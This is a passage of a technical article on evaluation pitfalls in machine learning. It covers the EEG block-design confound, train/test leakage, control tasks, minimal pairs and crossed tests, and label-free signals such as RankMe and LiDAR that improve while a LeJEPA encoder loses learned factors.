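The second row alone would be weak evidence against the original result, because this volunteer's EEG might have contained no readable trace of the photographs. The last row is much stronger evidence, because its labels are unrelated to what the photographs show, yet the unfiltered scores are as high as with real categories in blocks. The time of recording is therefore enough to produce a score like the original one. After filtering, the network still scored high but the SVM did not, so faster parts of the signal also identify the block.

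When Li and colleagues trained on five of the original six people and tested on the sixth, accuracy fell to about chance. That split keeps each test block out of the training data, but EEG also differs a lot between people, so either could explain the drop.

The journal version, *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments* (2020), reports the same broad pattern in six volunteers. Five of them sat through the blocks at least twice, and one of these also saw them in a different order. *Confounds in the Data* (Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues, 2022) reports that, for this volunteer, an SVM trained on one unfiltered session and tested on another scored 27.7% when the categories came in the same order and about 3% when the order differed. Testing on a separate session did not remove the confound when the order was the same, because each category still came at the same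 time after the start. Ahmed and colleagues write in *Object classification from randomized EEG trials* (2021) that the EEG signal "encodes a clock".

### The original team's reply

In *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020), Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues accept that slow drift inflated their first result, but deny that drift explains the whole result. When they kept only signals between 55 and 95 Hz, the original network scored 21.8% and a newer one, EEG-ChannelNet, scored 48.8%.

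Their main control used recordings from the ten seconds of blank screen between blocks. A classifier that recognises time should assign a blank-screen recording to the category shown just before or just after it. They counted either answer as correct, which makes chance 5%, and their four classifiers scored between 3.8% and 9.1%. This is evidence against a strong time cue in the filtered data, but it isn't conclusive, because the classifiers were trained only on recordings of people viewing photographs. The change to a black screen may alter the signal enough to hide a cue that works within a block.

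Palazzo and colleagues also blame Li and colleagues' sessions, which lasted over 23 minutes with no reported break, compared with about four minutes in their own. They argue that bored volunteers stop attending to the photographs, which leaves mostly drift to classify. They add that Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each person, and that pooling data from several people makes drift less useful because it differs from person to person. In Palazzo and colleagues' own random-order sessions of 11.5 minutes, classifiers trained on pooled data with block labels scored at most 15.8%.

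The per-person results from Palazzo and colleagues still contain a sizeable time effect. Using the convolutional network from Li and colleagues, they obtained 33.5% accuracy on the block recordings and 19.6% on random-order recordings with block labels. The block labels were unrelated to the photographs in the random-order recordings, yet they gave more than half the accuracy of the real labels. Both teams found a time cue but disagree about its size. Both also found that accuracy was at chance when the photographs were shown in random order and labelled with their real categories. Palazzo and colleagues attribute this to the random-order format, because the responses to successive photographs overlap.

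Ahmed and colleagues addressed part of this objection by showing each photograph for two seconds, followed by a one-second blank. They recorded one man viewing 40,000 photographs in random order, in ten sessions over about half a year. The best of eight classifiers scored 7.0%, while EEG-ChannelNet scored 2.5%, which is chance. EEG therefore holds some information about the category, but these methods extract far less of it than the block results had suggested. The runs still lasted 20 minutes, and one man may not be typical.

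Bharadwaj, Wilbur and Siskind (2023), in *Still an Ineffective Method With supertrials/ERPs*, repeated the comparison on a large dataset without the block confound, this time with averaged recordings. Some methods beat chance, but the original team's did not. In *Rebuttal to 'Comments on "Decoding Brain Representations"'* (2024), Palazzo and colleagues call that evaluation ineffective and unfair. Researchers still dispute how much of the accuracy on filtered block recordings comes from the images. One person's block recordings can't resolve this, because each category occurs in only one block.

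*NeuroBridge* (2025) describes datasets with rapid image sequences as the essential benchmarks since then. Showing images rapidly does not remove the problem by itself. The dataset in *CrossPT-EEG* (2024) uses rapid sequences but groups the images by category. The earlier images in each group are used for training and the later ones for testing. Accuracy was clearly higher on the first few test images and levelled off by about the fourteenth, so the leak weakens as the time since the last training image grows. The accuracy after that point may still partly reflect drift that lasts for the whole group.

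### Near-copies on both sides of a split

A random split of video frames has the same fault as the block recordings. If a random 80% of the frames go into the training set, a test frame has a $1 - 0.2^{2}$, or 96%, chance of having at least one of its two immediate neighbours there. That neighbour is often a near-copy with the same label.

Suppose an engineer has 100 videos, ten for each of ten actions, and trains a probe to read the action from frozen embeddings. For a share $r$ of the test frames, the probe recognises the video and gives the label it learned for that video, which is always correct. For the rest, its accuracy is $c$, the same as on a video it has never seen. With a random split of frames, the expected score is

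$$r + (1 - r)\,c$$

When the data are split by video, no frame of a test video is in the training set, so the score is $c$. The table applies this to three invented encoders. The random-label column shows the random-split score after each video is given one of the ten labels at random.

| Invented encoder | $r$ | Random split, real actions | Random split, random labels | Split by video, real actions |
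|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50% | 55% | 55% | 10% |
| A, records the video only | 90% | 91% | 91% | 10% |
| B, records the video and the action | 90% | 96% | 91% | 60% |

Encoder A's features contain no information about actions and encoder B's contain a good deal, but the random split shrinks the gap between their scores from 50 points to 5. Comparison with the untrained encoder doesn't reveal the problem either, because encoder A beats it by 36 points on the random split only by being better at recognising videos. The category test that Orhan and colleagues ran on one child's recordings had a milder form of this weakness, since test frames could come from the same few minutes as training frames.

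How to split the data depends on where the encoder will be used. Splitting by video is enough if new videos will come from the same places as the old ones. If the encoder has to work in unfamiliar kitchens, all the videos from one kitchen belong on the same side of the split. Splitting by session also separates one day's lighting, clothes and camera settings from another's.

Splitting the data by session does not remove the cue that Ahmed and colleagues found in repeated sessions. For example, if people in a fixed camera's view eat at noon every day, a probe can identify "eating" from a clock or the daylight, even on a day that was not in its training data. The test needs days with a different schedule.

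Repeated photographs can cause a related leak. In *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (2025), Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind examined 19 papers that used one EEG dataset, in which each of ten people saw the same 72 photographs 72 times. At least 18 of the papers had trained and tested classifiers on responses to the same photographs. Spampinato's team had avoided this leak by keeping all recordings of a photograph on the same side of the train/test split.

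Kilgallen and colleagues measured the effect by training each model once and testing it both on new responses to photographs from the training set and on responses to other photographs. They estimate that testing on photographs from the training set inflated the accuracy of the published models by 4.46% to 7.42%. The inflation was larger for more accurate models, so the leak can also distort a ranking. They recommend grouped cross-validation, which divides the photographs into groups and tests on each group once, after training on the others. Each group should have the same mix of categories. The same procedure works with videos or places as the groups, although each model then trains on fewer videos or places.

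When new recordings aren't available, one can look for hints of this problem in the classifier's errors. *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) examines a dataset in which all recordings of a letter come from the same period of the session. The classifier's errors were concentrated between neighbours in the alphabet, such as f and g, rather than only between letters written with similar movements. If the volunteers wrote the letters in alphabetical order, neighbouring letters were also close in time. One can likewise check whether a video probe confuses actions recorded one after the other.

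### Random labels, random weights and random codes

The random-label column in the invented example is a control task. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 for probes of language models. They gave each word a random label that it kept in every sentence, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. The difference between the probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task measures how much of its success is not due to memorising. In the table, this difference is 0 points for encoder A and 5 for encoder B.

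The control's labels should stay the same across any group of frames that the probe might be memorising. Giving each video one random label measures how well the probe can exploit recognising the video. A new random label for every frame would miss the leak, because neighbouring frames would no longer share a label. Li and colleagues ran a suitable control by using block numbers as labels, and the classifier scored as well on these as on the real categories.

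Kilgallen and colleagues assigned their photographs to meaningless categories. Every model could distinguish these categories when the training and test data both included responses to the same photographs. They note that the same method could be used to "prove" extrasensory perception. When data are properly split by video, random labels can't be predicted for new videos, so a control score clearly above chance suggests that the training and test sets share duplicates.

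Comparing a pretrained model with an untrained baseline shows whether pretraining added the information. In the Pong experiment by Karmann and colleagues, this comparison showed that default training had removed information about the ball from the embedding. Without the baseline, one might have concluded that the architecture couldn't represent the ball.

Spampinato's team trained a vision system to reproduce the EEG embeddings of photographs, then used its output to recognise objects in another collection, Caltech 101, with 89.7% accuracy. In another control, Li and colleagues replaced the EEG embeddings with random lists of numbers, made by adding noise to one basic list per category. A classifier using the resulting features scored 95.9%, compared with 94.9% for one using the vision network's ordinary output. Good accuracy on Caltech 101 therefore didn't require any information from a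 brain.

### Minimal pairs

Splitting by video removes near-copies, but a model can still use a cue shared by many videos, such as the swimming pool in videos labeled "diving". A minimal pair makes such a cue useless by keeping it the same in two videos that require different answers. In *A Shortcut-aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (2025), Krojer, Komeili and colleagues at Meta apply this to models that answer questions about videos. Their benchmark has about 55,000 multiple-choice examples. Each video has a visually similar partner with the same question and the opposite answer, and a model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both.

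A model that relies on the shared scenery gives the same answer for both videos in a pair and scores zero, while random guessing scores 25%. People scored 92.9%, and the best open model at the time scored 40.2%. Scoring each video separately would have made the same model look more capable. If its two answers were independent, 40.2% of pairs would correspond to about 63% of single videos, since $0.63^{2}$ is about 0.40.

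Minimal pairs rule out only the cues that both videos share. A clip and its reversal also look nearly the same and need opposite answers, but the network that Wei and colleagues trained could tell them apart by compression traces in black borders.

### Crossed tests and what a probe leaves open

In a crossed test, the suspected cue and the content point to different answers. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) used one in *When Listening Becomes Easier* to test models that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. They trained each model in simulation on two tasks that involved moving a bowl, each with a different camera viewpoint, so the viewpoint was enough to identify the task without the instruction. In the crossed test, they paired each instruction with the other task's viewpoint.

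They also tried a remedy called task scrubbing. During training, an added classifier tries to identify the task from the model's visual features, while the visual part of the model learns to make that classifier fail. The table gives averages over three training runs for three of the models:

| Model | Success, usual viewpoint | Success, crossed | Followed the viewpoint, crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
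| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| π0 with scrubbing | 69% | 48% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| SmolVLA with scrubbing | 74% | 73% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% |
| π0.5 with scrubbing | 45% | 28% | 28% |

Without scrubbing, π0 succeeded 70% of the time from the usual viewpoints, which hid the fact that it ignored the instruction almost completely. SmolVLA also failed most crossed trials, but it never attempted the task that matched the viewpoint. A low score on crossed trials is therefore not enough to diagnose a shortcut, and the test also has to record what the model does instead. One π0.5 run still followed the viewpoint in about 90% of crossed trials, which the average doesn't show, so a single training run can be misleading.

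After scrubbing, π0 no longer followed the viewpoint. Linear probes trained on the scrubbed models' visual features could still identify the task that went with each image, so the features contained the information even though the model had mostly stopped relying on it. A probe learns its own weights, so it can pick out numbers that the rest of the model barely uses. Its success shows that a simple model could use the information, but not that the tested model does.

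A probe's failure can also be misleading. During scrubbing, the added classifier's accuracy fell to chance or below, even though probes trained afterwards succeeded. Gerigk and colleagues explain that the visual features kept changing, so the classifier had no stable signal to learn from. This instability also made the written instruction easier for the robot to use than the visual features.

To find out whether a model relies on a cue, one has to change the cue and check whether the model's output changes. Retraining without the cue, as in the experiment with black borders, shows how well a new network performs without it, whereas a crossed test is run on the existing network.

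A frozen video encoder outputs only embeddings, but one can train a small classifier on them using clips of cooking in a kitchen and exercise in a gym, then test it on clips of cooking in the gym and exercise in the kitchen. If the classifier labels the test clips by room, the room is easier to use from the embedding than the action, though the embedding may still contain the action. Training a probe on all four combinations and testing it in new rooms can show whether it does.

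## Training signals that improve while learned factors are lost

Crossed tests and carefully split probes need labels, which engineers often lack while an encoder is training, so they watch the loss and statistics that require only the embeddings. In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, Kakati (2026) tested eleven such signals on encoders that lost part of what they had learned, using generated images whose content was known exactly.

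### An image generator with three known factors

The images come from a simplified simulation of a particle detector. A particle deposits energy in four layers, and each layer becomes one channel of a 64×64 image. Three numbers, called factors, determine the pattern. The energy mainly sets overall brightness, and two shape coordinates set how the brightness is spread over the layers. The simulation then draws 100 random points per layer from this pattern, which makes the image grainy.

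The two images in a positive pair have the same three factors and differ only in their random points. The factors are therefore the content, and the training task does not favor discarding them.

Kakati trained the encoders with a reduced version of LeJEPA, a method that Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, designed to prevent collapse without a second, slowly updated encoder. For an image with $V$ views, whose embeddings $z_{1}$ to $z_{V}$ have the average $\bar{z}$, the loss is essentially

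$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\, \frac{1}{V} \sum_{v=1}^{V} \lVert z_{v} - \bar{z} \rVert^{2} + \lambda\, \mathrm{SIGReg}$$

The first term pulls the views together. SIGReg, the penalty that LeWorldModel also uses, compares the embeddings with a standard normal distribution along many random directions. LeJEPA applies this loss to the output of the projector, a small extra network that engineers discard after training.

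At each saved checkpoint, Kakati froze the encoder and trained a linear probe for each factor on 4,000 images, then scored it on 2,000 separately generated ones, which avoids the near-copies that inflated the brain-recording results. The score for a factor $y$ with predictions $\hat{y}$ and average $\bar{y}$ is

$$R^{2} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i} (y_{i} - \hat{y}_{i})^{2}}{\sum_{i} (y_{i} - \bar{y})^{2}}$$

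A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. Kakati calls the mean over the three factors readability.

### Lower readability, lower loss

In nine of ten runs with default settings, readability rose, then dropped abruptly by 0.14 to 0.28 and never returned to its peak, while the loss kept falling. Across 28 declining runs with varied settings, median readability was 0.97 at the peak and 0.77 at the end. An untrained encoder scored 0.56 at the default graininess, so a typical declining run lost roughly half of the readability that training had added.

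A check for collapse would not have revealed the problem either. The usual measure is RankMe, which Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) introduced in *RankMe*. It estimates how many directions the embeddings effectively use. If $\sigma_{1}$ to $\sigma_{K}$ are the singular values of the table of embeddings, which measure how far the embeddings extend in each direction, then

$$\mathrm{RankMe} = \exp\left(-\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{k} \log p_{k}\right), \qquad p_{k} = \frac{\sigma_{k}}{\sum_{j} \sigma_{j}}$$

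With two directions, for example:

| Singular values | Shares $p_{k}$ | RankMe |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.38 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.00 |

A falling RankMe is a sign of dimensional collapse, but in Kakati's declining runs it rose.

RankMe is calculated from the size of each direction, regardless of what the direction encodes. If the first direction encodes a ferry and the second encodes sensor noise, amplifying the noise raises RankMe from 1.38 to 2. *LiDAR* (Thilak, Huang and colleagues, 2023) points out that multiplying the embeddings by a matrix can change the singular values arbitrarily, and that even a random network can have a high effective rank.

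Part of the rise in RankMe in Kakati's runs came from the average embedding, which RankMe doesn't subtract. The average formed the largest direction in these runs, and that direction's share shrank. This can't explain the whole increase, because RankMe also rose in 11 of 13 declining runs after Kakati subtracted the average.

### Eleven signals and three kinds of alarm

The other signals included LiDAR and α-ReQ. LiDAR, from Thilak and colleagues, groups altered versions of the same input and measures how many directions separate the groups, after discounting variation within each group. This removes noise that differs between versions of an input, but not a shortcut that they share. If neighbouring video frames form the groups, a clock printed on the frames differs between groups but hardly changes within them, so LiDAR would count the clock as useful.

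α-ReQ sorts the variances along the principal components from largest to smallest and fits them with a power law, in which the $i$-th variance is proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. An exponent near 1 is supposed to indicate a good encoder, an idea that *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (2022) supported with results from several architectures and training objectives.

Kakati compared 25 declining runs with 10 that did not decline. Eight of the eleven signals, including RankMe and LiDAR, made the declining runs look better at every checkpoint after the decline began. The loss and one other signal gave mixed results, and only α-ReQ was consistently better for the runs that had kept their readability. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the two groups had different mixes of settings and the runs without a decline had no natural starting point. Moving that point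 changed the results for SIGReg but left most of the others unchanged.

A signal that looks good overall might still change suddenly when the decline begins. Kakati therefore applied three standard methods for detecting change. One of them, CUSUM, adds up unexpected changes until the total crosses a threshold. An alarm counted as timely if it came within ten epochs of the start of the decline, where an epoch is 64,000 newly generated image pairs.

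The best combinations of signal and detection method caught 9 of 26 declines in time. They used SIGReg, a version of α-ReQ or an estimate of intrinsic dimension, which is roughly how many numbers it takes to describe the embeddings locally. RankMe caught 6, the loss 4 and LiDAR 3. SIGReg raised false alarms in 2 of the 13 runs without a decline, and the intrinsic dimension estimate did so in 6 or 7. The figure of 9 is optimistic because Kakati picked the best combinations after seeing the results, though other detection methods might do better.

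The signals were no more useful for choosing a checkpoint. In all 28 declining runs, the checkpoints with the lowest loss and the highest RankMe both came when the decline began or later. Choosing either one lost a median of 0.21 in readability compared with the best checkpoint, the same as keeping the last one. Choosing by α-ReQ tended to select early checkpoints, which lost little readability in these runs. In runs without a decline, it lost a median of 0.029, while keeping the last checkpoint lost almost nothing.

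One version of LiDAR did detect most declines, with timely alarms for 23 to 25 of the 26 and at most one false alarm. Kakati had mistakenly built its groups from images that shared only their energy, with new shape coordinates for each image. The groups differed mainly in energy, so the score changed sharply when energy became less readable. An engineer with unlabelled video couldn't build such groups without knowing the factors and how to vary one while holding another fixed. The score also rose during the decline, so anyone who read it as a measure of quality would have mistaken the decline for an improvement.

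### Checks on the decline

A linear probe can miss information that an encoder has rearranged into a more complicated form. Kakati therefore tried two nonlinear probes and several linear ones that read separate parts of the image, and all of them showed the drop. This shows that the factors became harder to read and makes it less likely that the information had only changed form, but another probe might still recover it.

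Kakati also trained ten masked autoencoders, which reconstruct hidden parts of an image, on images from the same generator for the same number of epochs. Readability was highest at the end of training in all ten, so the images themselves didn't make a decline inevitable.

In 55 of 56 declines across all the experiments, the encoders lost almost exactly the same combination of the three factors, weighted roughly equally. Two other combinations stayed almost perfectly readable in the runs that Kakati examined in detail. I find this pattern more informative than the average score, because general damage to the encoder would probably not affect the same combination so consistently.

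The cause is unknown. Kakati considers feature suppression, which here would have to remove a feature the encoder had already learned. Even in an untrained encoder, the lost combination was among those on which the two views agreed least, and it was harder to read than most, so it may have been vulnerable from the start. But the lost combination involved energy, and the one hardest to read barely did. Instability in the training algorithm is another possible cause.

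The decline hasn't been shown to be a shortcut, since no experiment found another cue that replaced the lost combination. It still matters for detecting shortcuts, because most of these signals measure how the embeddings are spread and would have the same difficulty detecting that an encoder had switched from encoding objects to encoding frame order.

### Related factors instead of identical ones

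One change removed the decline. Instead of giving both images in a pair the same shape coordinates, Kakati mixed each coordinate $z$ with a fresh random value $\eta$ to make the second image's coordinate:

$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^{2}}\, \eta$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two coordinates, and both images still had the same energy. Readability did not decline in any of these runs. In six runs of 1,000 epochs with $\rho = 0.9$, it ended within 0.012 of its peak. The corresponding runs with identical factors lasted only 300 epochs, so the comparison is not exact, but readability still declined in nine of those ten runs.

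The same distinction between related and identical factors appears in a theorem about LeJEPA. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) assume that the factors are independent and normally distributed, and that the formula above links the two views with $\rho$ strictly between 0 and 1. They also assume that the embedding has as many dimensions as there are factors and exactly the distribution that SIGReg aims for. They prove that the loss is then lowest if and only if the embedding is a rotation or reflection of the true factors, which means a linear probe could read every factor from it perfectly.

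The proof splits each number in the embedding into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, with shares $w_{1}, w_{2}, w_{3}, \dots$ of its variance. The correlation between the two views is then

$$w_{1}\rho + w_{2}\rho^{2} + w_{3}\rho^{3} + \dots$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, a linear feature has a correlation of 0.9 between views, a quadratic one 0.81 and a cubic one 0.73, so any nonlinear distortion makes the views agree less. When the views have identical factors, $\rho = 1$ and all these correlations are 1, so a badly scrambled embedding reaches the same loss as a faithful one.

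The guarantee weakens before $\rho$ reaches 1. If the agreement loss is $\delta$ above its minimum, the main term in the bound on the recovery error is

$$D = \frac{\delta}{2\rho(1-\rho)}$$

With $\delta = 0.01$, $D$ is 0.06 at $\rho = 0.9$ and 0.51 at $\rho = 0.99$.

This theorem doesn't cover Kakati's experiments, so it isn't enough to explain their result. The energy stayed identical in both views even in the runs that didn't decline, and it wasn't normally distributed. The projector had 16 outputs for three factors. The theorem also describes the best possible encoder, so it doesn't explain why the encoder first learned a combination of factors and then lost it during training. Its assumption about SIGReg may not hold in practice either. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) reports that the agreement term conflicts with the target distribution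 and that trained encoders don't reach that distribution.

Klindt and colleagues found in small simulations that nearly identical pairs can harm recovery at some settings. They attribute this to the agreement term becoming so small that SIGReg dominates. This does not appear to explain Kakati's declines. Giving SIGReg more weight should then have made them more common, but raising $\lambda$ from 0.02 to the recommended 0.05 reduced them from nine of ten runs to three of ten.

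### Comparing finished models

Most of the evidence for label-free signals comes from a different use, choosing among models that have finished training. Garrido and colleagues trained 110 models with five methods and used RankMe to choose settings such as the learning rate. On average, ImageNet accuracy was less than half a percentage point lower than when labels were used to choose the settings. They describe a high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and advise against using it to compare different training methods.

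Thilak and colleagues compared RankMe and LiDAR on I-JEPA, a JEPA for photographs. In the table, Kendall's τ is 1 if the signal ranks the models in the same order as their accuracy, and about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

| Basis for choosing | Kendall's τ | Accuracy of the chosen model |
|---|---|---|
| RankMe | 0.58 | 56.8% |
| RankMe on images altered as in training | 0.75 | 67.9% |
| LiDAR | 0.82 | 67.9% |
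| Labels | – | 70.6% |

LiDAR was best at ranking the models, but RankMe was as good at picking a single model when computed on the altered images. Thilak and colleagues also report that LiDAR was sometimes negatively correlated with accuracy, particularly for VICReg with large embeddings.

The training loss can also be informative. Balestriero and LeCun found that a lower LeJEPA loss went with higher accuracy across many training settings, with a rank correlation of about 0.85, or nearly 0.99 after adjusting for $\lambda$. Klindt and colleagues also found that the loss predicted how well an encoder recovered the factors, but they looked only at runs with an $R^{2}$ above 0.9, which excludes the failures that matter most for monitoring.

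In *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) tested seven metrics on 260 vision models and six datasets, with less encouraging results. Across all the models, RankMe's rank correlation with accuracy was only 0.09 to 0.46. The correlation was statistically significant in 23 of 24 cases within single architecture families, but on only two of the six datasets among the 32 self-supervised models. They also found no support for the idea that an α-ReQ exponent near 1 is best. Intrinsic dimension was the most reliable metric, and lower values corresponded to higher accuracy, but it was also one of the eight signals that favoured Kakati's declining runs.

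These findings are consistent with Kakati's. Poor training settings can leave an encoder with few usable directions, and RankMe detects this. Kakati's encoders lost one combination of factors while their embeddings became more evenly spread, so RankMe improved despite the loss.

It is unclear how often this happens outside Kakati's experiments. The experiments used one image generator, small encoders and a reduced version of LeJEPA, and the masked autoencoder was the only other method that learned anything from the images. Declines during training also occur with natural photographs. *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found across sixteen methods that longer training can worsen performance on tasks such as outlining the objects in a picture.

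Label-free signals do not always fail within a run. Thilak and colleagues tracked I-JEPA encoders through training and found that RankMe peaked early, far from the point of best accuracy, while LiDAR rose steadily and followed accuracy much more closely. In Kakati's runs, however, LiDAR with correctly built groups usually rose through the decline.
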